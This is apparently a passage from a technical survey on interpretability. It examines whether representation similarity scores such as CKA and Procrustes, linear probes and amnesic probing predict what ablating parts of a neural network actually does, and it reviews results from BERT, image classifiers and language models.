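Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set two requirements for a similarity score. It should be sensitive, meaning that it moves when a layer changes in a way that affects behaviour, and specific, meaning that it barely moves when the change doesn't affect behaviour. They tested CKA, three versions of CCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, a measure from the 1960s. To compute the Procrustes distance, one scales two centred activation matrices to the same total size, rotates one until it lies as close as possible to the other, and adds up the squared differences that remain:

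$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^{2}=2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_{*}$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{*}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance runs from 0 to 2. High-variance directions dominate it less than they dominate CKA. If both layers spread their activations ten times as far along one direction as along another, the first direction counts 100 times as much in the Procrustes distance and 10,000 times as much in CKA. But the Procrustes distance still doesn't reflect whether the two-unit networks described earlier compute the same function. It is 0.02 between networks A and B, which compute different functions, and 1.78 between A and its rescaled copy, which compute the same one.

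For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components (directions ordered by variance), smallest first, from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. They counted a change as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer in a BERT trained from a different random seed. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance met this threshold, and by then a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The threshold was about 85% of components for Procrustes and 55% for projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to combinations of units that account for more of the layer's activity.

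PWCCA did badly on specificity instead. Layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT trained with a different random seed than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the seed changed the score more than a large change in depth did.

Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a general procedure. They collected many versions of a layer, took the best-performing one as a reference, and tested whether versions further from it by a given score also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

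| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT layer and seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
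| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image networks | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Ding and colleagues offered the antonym, numerical and corrupted-image tests as a challenge set on which no score did better than chance. The scores failed most clearly on the numerical test, where the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the models differed less on these tests than on the misleading sentence pairs, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

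All the high correlations in the table are with probing accuracy. Correlations with the network's own accuracy ranged from moderate to none. Even the test that deleted components trained a probe on what was left rather than running BERT's own later layers on it. Depth probably also raises the correlations with probing accuracy, because layers far apart in a network tend to differ both in geometry and in how much a probe can extract from them.

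The link with probing accuracy can also disappear when the networks are all about equally good. Shkolnikov (2026) measured how well linear probes could recover the joint angles of a hand from eight image models. Across the 28 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probing accuracy was 0.03. The least similar pair (CKA 0.41) had almost identical accuracy, while the most similar pair (CKA 0.88) differed by four times as much. Both differences were small, so there was little for CKA to predict. The probe also only had to recover five numbers from about a thousand units, and many different arrangements of activations could make that possible.

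### Removing units and layers

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units and measured the effect in two ways. One was the change in the network's own performance, which depends on the information that later layers use. The other was the change in what a linear decoder could read from the layer, which depends on the information available to later layers. They then checked which measure each similarity score followed more closely.

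Every score tested was more sensitive to the change in decodable information than to the change in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than CCA-based scores, but their lead was smaller when the scores were judged against performance. This is the most direct evidence on the question because both measurements come from the same ablation, so a difference between networks can't explain the gap.

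The result fits the mathematics of the scores, which measure average agreement between possible linear readouts. Harvey and Lipshutz point out that the usual argument from geometry to function assumes that the next layer has ready access to whatever a linear decoder can read from a layer. Even if it does, it may not use that information. Almudévar and Ortega reached a related conclusion from experiments in which CKA, RSA and Procrustes behaved as estimates of the information a limited predictor could extract.

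Language models allow another direct test, because one can delete a whole transformer layer and let the residual stream pass straight through. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the accuracy lost when each layer was deleted with the cosine similarity between the activations before and after that layer, using three models (Mistral, Pythia and OLMo) and ten datasets. Under the cosine measure, a layer that barely changes the activation's direction counts as unimportant. The two measures were somewhat correlated, but when the paper ranked layers from least to most important by each, the cosine ranking was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases. The paper also constructs a model in which deleting a layer that the cosine measure rates as nearly irrelevant reduces accuracy from perfect to zero. This is possible because later layers can depend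 heavily on a small component of the activation, and a small component barely affects the cosine.

Cosine similarity here compares one activation with another, while CKA compares the arrangement of many inputs, so the 53.6% figure doesn't apply to CKA. The test still matters in practice because choosing layers to delete is one of the few uses of a similarity measure where a wrong prediction about ablation does immediate harm.

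### What else moves the scores

Some of the mismatch comes from things that affect a score and have little to do with the network's computation. A single unusual input can be enough. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of a layer's activations move together. Take a copy of the layer, leave a fraction $\rho$ of its activations where they are, and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

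$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the activations that stayed put, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activations, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions they occupy. Because CKA subtracts averages first, moving one activation out of $n$ is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, which makes $\rho=1/n$. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier that started at an ordinary distance from the centre and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is about 0.0005. One input in 10,000 has taken the score from 1 to almost 0. If the readout gives no weight to the direction of the shift, the output stays exactly the same.

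Davari and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They shifted the activations for one class in a direction that kept them on the correct side of the class boundaries. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at a much greater distance.

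They then retrained a network to keep its outputs while producing whatever CKA scores they chose. The original had 85.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for a version with high similarity between all layers and 85.4% for one with low similarity between all layers. They also made the table of scores between layers look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy stayed at or above 85.3%. In the last hidden layer of one manipulated network, training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, which matches the theorem even though nobody had specified that method.

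These networks were deliberately manipulated, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They worry more about cases where researchers don't know how a model was made, as with many downloaded models. The retrained networks also may not have kept the same internal mechanism, since retraining changed the weights and equal accuracy doesn't prove that each layer kept its causal role. The shifted activations are a cleaner example, because one can see that the shift need not affect the readout.

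Scores can also be too high because two networks received the same inputs. If two photographs have similar pixels, their activations in an early layer will probably be similar in any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of an image classifier. At the first layer, the CKA between these two networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar images.

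Cui and colleagues' correction starts from the table of similarities between the inputs themselves. They use regression to estimate how much of each layer's similarity table the input similarities explain, subtract that part and compute CKA on the remainder. The corrected scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, the expected order. In another test, they fine-tuned a language model on text in several languages and checked whether training on a language less like English moved the representation further from where it began. The correlation was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version.

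The correction helped much less with predicting accuracy. Across 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, the rank correlation between CKA distance and difference in accuracy rose from 0.139 to 0.145 on corrupted images and from 0.163 to 0.167 on ordinary test images. So the inputs explain why unrelated networks can look alike, but correcting for them doesn't make CKA a good predictor of what networks do.

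Category structure causes a similar problem in trained networks. Any competent classifier has to separate dogs from cars, so two classifiers will score as highly similar even if they treat individual dogs quite differently. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) shows that this shared structure dominates CKA when the images span many categories. The most similar models in its pool were those with the lowest capacity, which the paper attributes to their having little room to represent anything beyond the categories. When the paper restricted the images to dog breeds, that source of similarity disappeared and differences between model designs appeared. The study didn't ablate anything, so its evidence about ablation is indirect. But a CKA score computed on images from many categories can't be expected to predict the effect of removing a component that matters only for telling spaniels from terriers.

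The relationship can even reverse, with models more similar on problems that most of them fail. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Two models of about 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Pairs of models were also more similar when they gave different answers to a problem (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows fewer correct methods, but they present this as a guess made after seeing the data.

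Randomly initialised language models were more similar to each other than trained ones were (0.864 against 0.612), so architecture and shared inputs probably account for much of the apparent agreement. Usama and Chang also looked for a signal that models share about whether they will answer correctly, and removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions. The effect may be small because the ablation removed very little, since a probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

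### Similar streams with unequal effects

*Ablate and Rescue* compares CKA with ablation in a single language model with 781 million parameters, 36 layers, and four parallel residual streams instead of one. At each layer, learned weights combine the streams into one input and then distribute the layer's output back among them. If two streams had interchangeable contents and later layers used them in the same way, ablating either one should do about the same damage.

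The researchers set two streams to zero at one layer and measured the KL divergence between the damaged and intact models' next-token distributions. Then they restored one of the two streams to its original value and calculated

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{KL divergence with one stream restored}}{\text{KL divergence with both removed}}$$

A recovery of 100% would mean that removing the other stream no longer harmed the model. In the middle layers, the CKA scores form a checkerboard in which streams 0 and 2 are similar to each other, as are streams 1 and 3. The paper shows these scores only as heat maps, without values, so we can't say precisely how similar the streams in each pair are.

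The published recovery figures, averaged over layers, cover all six pairs:

| Streams removed | Similar by CKA in the middle layers | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Yes | 80.6% | 74.8% | 5.8 points |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 66.6% | 82.4% | 15.9 points |
| 0 and 1 | No | 84.4% | 58.7% | 25.7 points |
| 0 and 3 | No | 71.1% | 66.5% | 4.7 points |
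| 1 and 2 | No | 58.5% | 81.1% | 22.6 points |
| 2 and 3 | No | 72.8% | 71.5% | 1.3 points |

*Ablate and Rescue* highlights streams 1 and 3, which are similar by CKA but have very different effects on the output. The other rows make the CKA grouping look even less informative, because the two smallest gaps (streams 2 and 3, and streams 0 and 3) are both between streams from different groups. All three large gaps involve stream 1, which recovers less than the other stream in each pair. Stream 1 seems to matter less in general, which its similarity to stream 3 does not indicate.

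A large gap shows that two streams aren't interchangeable, but streams with a small gap could still carry different information of about equal importance. One possible explanation for a large gap despite high CKA similarity is that CKA ignores both a stream's overall scale and the weight later layers give it, so two streams could hold the same pattern while the model relies mainly on one of them.

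These results come from one weak model, which was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens and passed a basic knowledge check on just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Setting a stream to zero can also give later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive, in which case some of the damage comes from that unfamiliar activation. The researchers kept the mixing weights fixed at their values from the intact run, so the model couldn't change how it combined the remaining streams. The averages also include layers outside the middle of the network, where the CKA groups are less distinct. These limitations don't make the two similar streams equal, but the size of the gap could be quite different with another ablation method or a better-trained model.

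*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* deliberately changes a network's internal organisation and checks whether the similarity scores change too. The researchers trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For 20 of them, they added a training penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits, so that units preferring the same digit responded alike. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy.

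At the most closely studied penalty strength, the similarity scores hardly changed. CKA to the ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without the penalty, RSA was 0.961 with it and 0.958 without, and a Procrustes-based score was 0.941 with it and 0.950 without. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, a measure of unit organisation, which compares units' response patterns, fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% compared with 31.8%), and a gradient-based estimate suggested that each class depended on a more separate set of units.

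How much this counts against CKA depends on what it is used for. CKA and RSA ignore rotations of a layer by design, and a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones without changing what the layer as a whole contributes. A score that responded to every such change would pick up differences that don't affect the output. The lower accuracy on blurred digits is harder to dismiss because it shows that the networks behave differently outside their usual inputs, though the difference is fairly small. The researchers also used gradients rather than ablating the specialised units, and they say that their measure of organisation does not identify causal circuits.

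In the same paper, a random 5% of the neurons recorded from animal visual systems scored near the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the full population. The researchers couldn't remove the other 95% from the animals to see the effect, but a score that barely changes when most of the units are missing can't be much help in estimating what losing them would do.

### Where the scores do track behaviour

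Some studies are more favourable to similarity measures. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared measures by how well they separated trained from untrained models and how well they agreed with behavioural measures. Linear CKA and Procrustes did best on both. Linear predictivity, a measure popular in neuroscience that tests how well one system's activity predicts another's, agreed only moderately with behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between the similarity of language models and how they behave when they interact. The trends held for four variants of CKA and two ways of combining scores across layers.

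Ding and colleagues' test with misleading sentence pairs also suggests that similarity scores can predict how networks behave. The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences but very different accuracy on the misleading ones. The scores used only activations from ordinary sentences, yet they correlated at around 0.5 with accuracy on the misleading ones. Procrustes and PWCCA predicted this accuracy better than CKA did, so some of their sensitivity to random seeds must reflect real differences between networks.

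These results don't really conflict with the ablation studies. Models that share training data and design often have similar activations and behaviour, so similarity in activations can predict similarity in behaviour across a varied collection of models. Predicting the effect of an ablation is a different task because it concerns one component of one model. Even if the correlation across models is real, it could be useless for identifying which of two similar layers a particular model depends on.

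### Building use into the comparison

If similarity scores fail because they ignore the readout, an obvious remedy is to include a readout in the comparison. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows what this can add. It fits a linear map from one language model's activations to another's and compares two tests of whether the map is correct. A descriptive test accepts the map if either its accuracy at reconstructing new activations or the CKA between the models exceeds 0.5. CKA doesn't depend on the map, so it stays the same even when a random rotation of the map destroys the correspondence. Over four combinations of model and layer, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 20 deliberately meaningless maps. A test of whether interventions carried over from one model to the other rejected every meaningless map and accepted the genuine one in all four cases. Four combinations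 is a small sample, and the descriptive test was lenient because a high CKA was enough to pass. A test based on reconstruction alone would have rejected the randomly rotated map, which had a reconstruction accuracy ($R^2$) of about −0.96.

The best-known method of this kind is the stitching test described earlier, in which a small stitching layer translates activations from one network (the donor) for another (the receiver). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

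$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}\left(f_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\right)-\mathcal{L}(f)$$

where $r$ is the donor's early layers, $f$ is the receiver, $f_{>\ell}$ is the part of the receiver after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a family of simple maps such as linear ones. The donor and the receiver stay fixed and only $s$ learns. A penalty of zero means that the receiver does as well with the donor's activations as with its own.

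The penalty is in meaningful units, such as percentage points of error, and irrelevant activity need not increase it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can discard the noise. In their experiments, image networks trained from different random starts could be stitched with at most 3 percentage points of extra error, and networks trained with and without labels with at most 5. CKA between the latter ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, with no consistent pattern. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, because a donor trained on more data sometimes improved the receiver. CKA is symmetric, so it can only show that the two differ. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also found that CKA varied among stitched networks that performed well.

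A low stitching penalty, however, doesn't show that two networks compute in the same way. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and took the high penalty as evidence that the stitching layer wasn't solving the task by itself. But Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that stitching can succeed where it arguably shouldn't. They stitched together networks with very different biases, and networks trained on unrelated tasks with different kinds of data. They could even stitch clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. If the noise for each class forms its own cluster, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to some activation that the receiver assigns to the right class. The donor then has to separate the classes, but it doesn't need to represent anything else that the receiver normally represents.

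Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tries to close this gap by exchanging part of an activation rather than replacing all of it. The method learns one rotation (with a scale) for each network. After the rotation, the first few coordinates should hold the information that affects behaviour, and the rest should hold everything else. For a target activation $h_t$ and a source activation $h_s$ from another network, the exchange is

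$$\tilde{h}_t=Q_t^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_t h_t+D\,Q_s h_s\big)$$

where $Q_t$ and $Q_s$ are the two learned maps and $D$ keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero. (If the networks differ in width, $D$ also pads or trims.) The target network then continues from $\tilde{h}_t$, and the experimenter checks whether its output matches what the transferred information should produce. Training includes exchanges in both directions and within each network, and the reported score comes from the worst direction. One network can't pass merely because it can imitate the other.

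Grant tested the method on a counting task in which a network receives between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and has to produce the same number of responses. A recurrent network and a transformer both learned this almost perfectly, but in different ways. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, while the transformer recomputes the number at each step from the symbols it has received. Changing the transformer's hidden state at one step therefore doesn't change its later counting. Exchanging hidden states between the two networks mostly failed, as expected from this difference, although the networks looked more similar by CKA and RSA. The similarity scores did not reflect a difference in causal role that researchers already knew about from earlier work.

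The task also shows why stitching can be too permissive. Between two recurrent networks, stitching worked almost perfectly through a two-dimensional map, while Grant's method needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the entire activation, so it needs only one workable activation for each output. It can also use parts of the donor's activation that have no effect on the donor's behaviour. In a partial exchange, the transferred coordinates have to work with the rest of the target activation.

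Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search doesn't guarantee that the exchanged coordinates are free of irrelevant activity. Most of the tests also use small networks and simple number tasks. The largest uses copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others to be nontoxic. Information transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. But nontoxic models exchanged information with toxic ones about as well as with each other, so matching a nontoxic reference wouldn't show that a new model is nontoxic.

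A different approach keeps the idea of geometry and changes how it measures length. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, measure a small movement of an activation by how much it changes the model's output. Let $p(y\mid z)$ be the probability of output $y$ when the activation is $z$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F(z)=\sum_y p(y\mid z)\,g_y g_y^{\top},\qquad g_y=\nabla_z\log p(y\mid z)$$

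and for a small change $\delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid z+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F(z)\,\delta$$

Under this measure, a direction has length zero if changes along it don't affect the later layers' output, however much the activations vary in that direction. The measure would therefore give no weight to the high-variance unit that made the CKA score misleading in the two-unit example. Tanvir and Zhong use the matrix to find directions where changes in meaning affect the output more than changes in wording do. In language and image models, these directions separated the two kinds of change better than directions chosen by variance, and intervening on them changed behaviour selectively, as the method predicts.

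This method works within one model, so it doesn't yet replace CKA for comparing two models. It is also accurate only for small changes around a particular activation, and ablation often makes a large one. Suppose a language model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9999. Small changes to the activation then hardly affect the output, so nearly every direction has a Fisher length close to zero. Removing a whole direction might still change the answer, and the reliable way to check is to run the ablation.

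## Does a successful probe show that the network uses what it reads?

A probe detects one named property, such as whether a noun is plural, while a similarity score covers a whole layer. This makes it easier to test whether the network uses what the probe finds. A researcher can remove the property from the activations or replace it with its opposite, then check whether the output changes. Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns old language models. It began with doubts about what a probe's accuracy measures.

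### What the probe learns by itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training and not from anything the network worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task uses the same text and the same labels, but gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be number 17. No rule of English connects cats with 17, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If a probe does much better on the real task than on the control task, memorisation probably doesn't explain its score. (Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, a word that later work on interventions uses for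 something else.)

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

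The control task can also change which layer appears to represent a property better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger gap between accuracy on the real task and the control task (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably widen the gap. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units widened it from 4.5 points to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy.

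*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks ignore context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same control label, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's label, which is very different from what a good part-of-speech tagger does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control task contradicted other tests of its method, which extracts properties by prompting the model. The other tests suggested that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself, but its 74.5% score on the control task would make it the most able. The paper questions the assumption that representations don't encode random labels. If the representation makes words easy to identify, success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

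Many current probes avoid the memorisation problem by taking the difference between two average activations from one set of prompts and applying it to another set without further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) checks such probes against both shuffled labels and random directions. It scales each comparison by the spread of that control's scores, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average score. Passing such a test shows that the information is in the activation, but not whether later layers use it.

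### Information the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network would encode a property that couldn't help it with its task. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer.

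They then trained a probe on separate sentences to distinguish past from present. For one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The two accuracies were also close when the task was to tell whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% against 79.5%) or whether the object was (75.5% against 76.1%). The target words in the probe's test sentences never appeared in its training sentences, so it couldn't have memorised them.

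Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. Ravichander and colleagues took these from an earlier model. When the network started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. In a separate test on synthetic data, networks even encoded properties that appeared only as random noise.

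None of these networks was a transformer, and each had one narrow task. The result is harder to apply to a model trained to predict all kinds of text, because almost any property of language helps predict some text. For such a model, the useful question is whether a particular layer's encoding of the property affects a particular output, which requires an intervention to answer.

### Amnesic probing, step by step

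Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe itself into a tool for intervention. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights supply one or more directions.
2. Ablate each of these directions by subtracting the activation's component along it.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.
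4. Pass what is left of the activation to the rest of the network and measure how much its performance on the main task changes.

The loop in steps 1 to 3 is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had developed to remove bias from models. Amnesic probing adds two controls. The first removes as many random directions as INLP removed, because removing that many could hurt performance whatever they encode. The second gives the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrains the final step. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

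Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, the transformer tested in the previous section, with word prediction as the main task. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Always guessing the most common class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
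|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest cases of decodable information that the output doesn't depend on. A probe could identify where phrases begin and end far better than chance, but removing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. The probe for grammatical relations had the lowest accuracy of the six, yet removing that information worsened BERT's predictions the most.

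Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal had a magnitude of only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues concluded that probing performance doesn't track importance, but that conclusion is less secure than the phrase-boundary result. Raw accuracy ranks the named-entity probe first, although that probe beats the simplest guess by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 from the same table. The higher correlation doesn't establish that probes measure importance either, because properties with more classes leave more room for gain, and removing them also deletes more directions from the network's representations. Six properties are too few to separate these explanations.

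The effect of removal also depended on the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Yet a probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. Removing phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. So a probe on the last layer may detect what remains of information that earlier layers have already used.

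The average over all words also hides large differences between parts of speech. When the word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example predicting "rotate" where the text had "and".

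### When removal takes too much

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions. Deleting a similar number of random directions lowered word accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop to 7.1% may have nothing to do with grammar. The problem comes from using a probe's direction to decide what to delete.

A two-unit example shows why. Let a property $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let an unrelated quantity $n$ be $+5$ or $-5$. The first unit's activation is $s+n$ and the second's is $n$. The best probe recovers $s$ exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. Projecting out that direction leaves $n+s/2$ in both units, and a new linear probe can still identify $s$ in three of the four combinations of $s$ and $n$. INLP therefore removes the remaining direction too. Both units are now zero, so the layer has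 also lost $n$, which later layers might need.

Mean projection uses the average activation for each class instead. In the example, the averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which differ only in the first unit. Removing that direction leaves $0$ in the first unit and $n$ in the second, so one step removes the property and keeps one copy of $n$.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does better still. It reads the property with the best probe and subtracts it along the difference in averages, which leaves $n$ in both units. The general formula is

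$$r(h)=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Reading from the right, one centres the activation, rescales it so that every direction has equal variance, uses $P$ to pick out the part that covaries with the property, and undoes the rescaling before subtracting. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, this removes at most one rescaled direction for a yes-or-no property, and makes the smallest average squared change among linear methods that achieve the same guarantee. The guarantee is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Some linear scores may still rank examples of the two classes better than chance, so even this removal isn't complete in every sense. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, also gives a more precise version for cases where the researcher knows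 each input's true label.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, and the figures in brackets show accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. Accuracy before any removal was again 94.1%.

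| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In this replication, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses them. The newer methods removed at most 45 directions, compared with up to 779 for INLP, and always did more damage than random removal. Their results support the original claim that BERT uses these properties, but suggest the effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

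Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest named entities or phrase boundaries, because they couldn't get the data. The phrase-boundary result is probably safe from this criticism, because a method that deletes too much will make unused information look useful, and even the cruder method found no effect. However, all these methods target information that a linear classifier can read, so later layers may still recover a property removed from an early layer by using its nonlinear traces.

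### Selective units that hardly matter

A related inference is that if a unit responds strongly to one class of image, the network needs that unit to recognise the class. Earlier studies had ablated selective units with inconsistent results. One removed a unit that was highly selective for the sentiment of a text and found almost no loss in performance. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested the inference in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101).

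For each class and layer, Hayne and colleagues sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Then they set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

Probes did well both with units that responded strongly to the class and with units that responded much less to it than to other classes. Ablating the weakly responding units had no effect on recognition. Even among the units that favoured the class, only ablating the most active group made a large difference. Ablating one such group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. For the junco, a small bird, ablating any one group in any layer lowered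 the ranking by no more than 60 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while other groups also mattered in the two newer networks.

The kind of ablation may explain part of this. A unit that stays quiet when a junco appears can help a probe rule out juncos, but it is already near zero on junco images, so setting it to zero changes very little. Zeroing a very active unit is a larger intervention. The experiment shows that good decoding doesn't predict the damage from removal, but it leaves open whether the quiet units contribute, since later layers might use their low activity as information.

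### A case where the network does use the encoding

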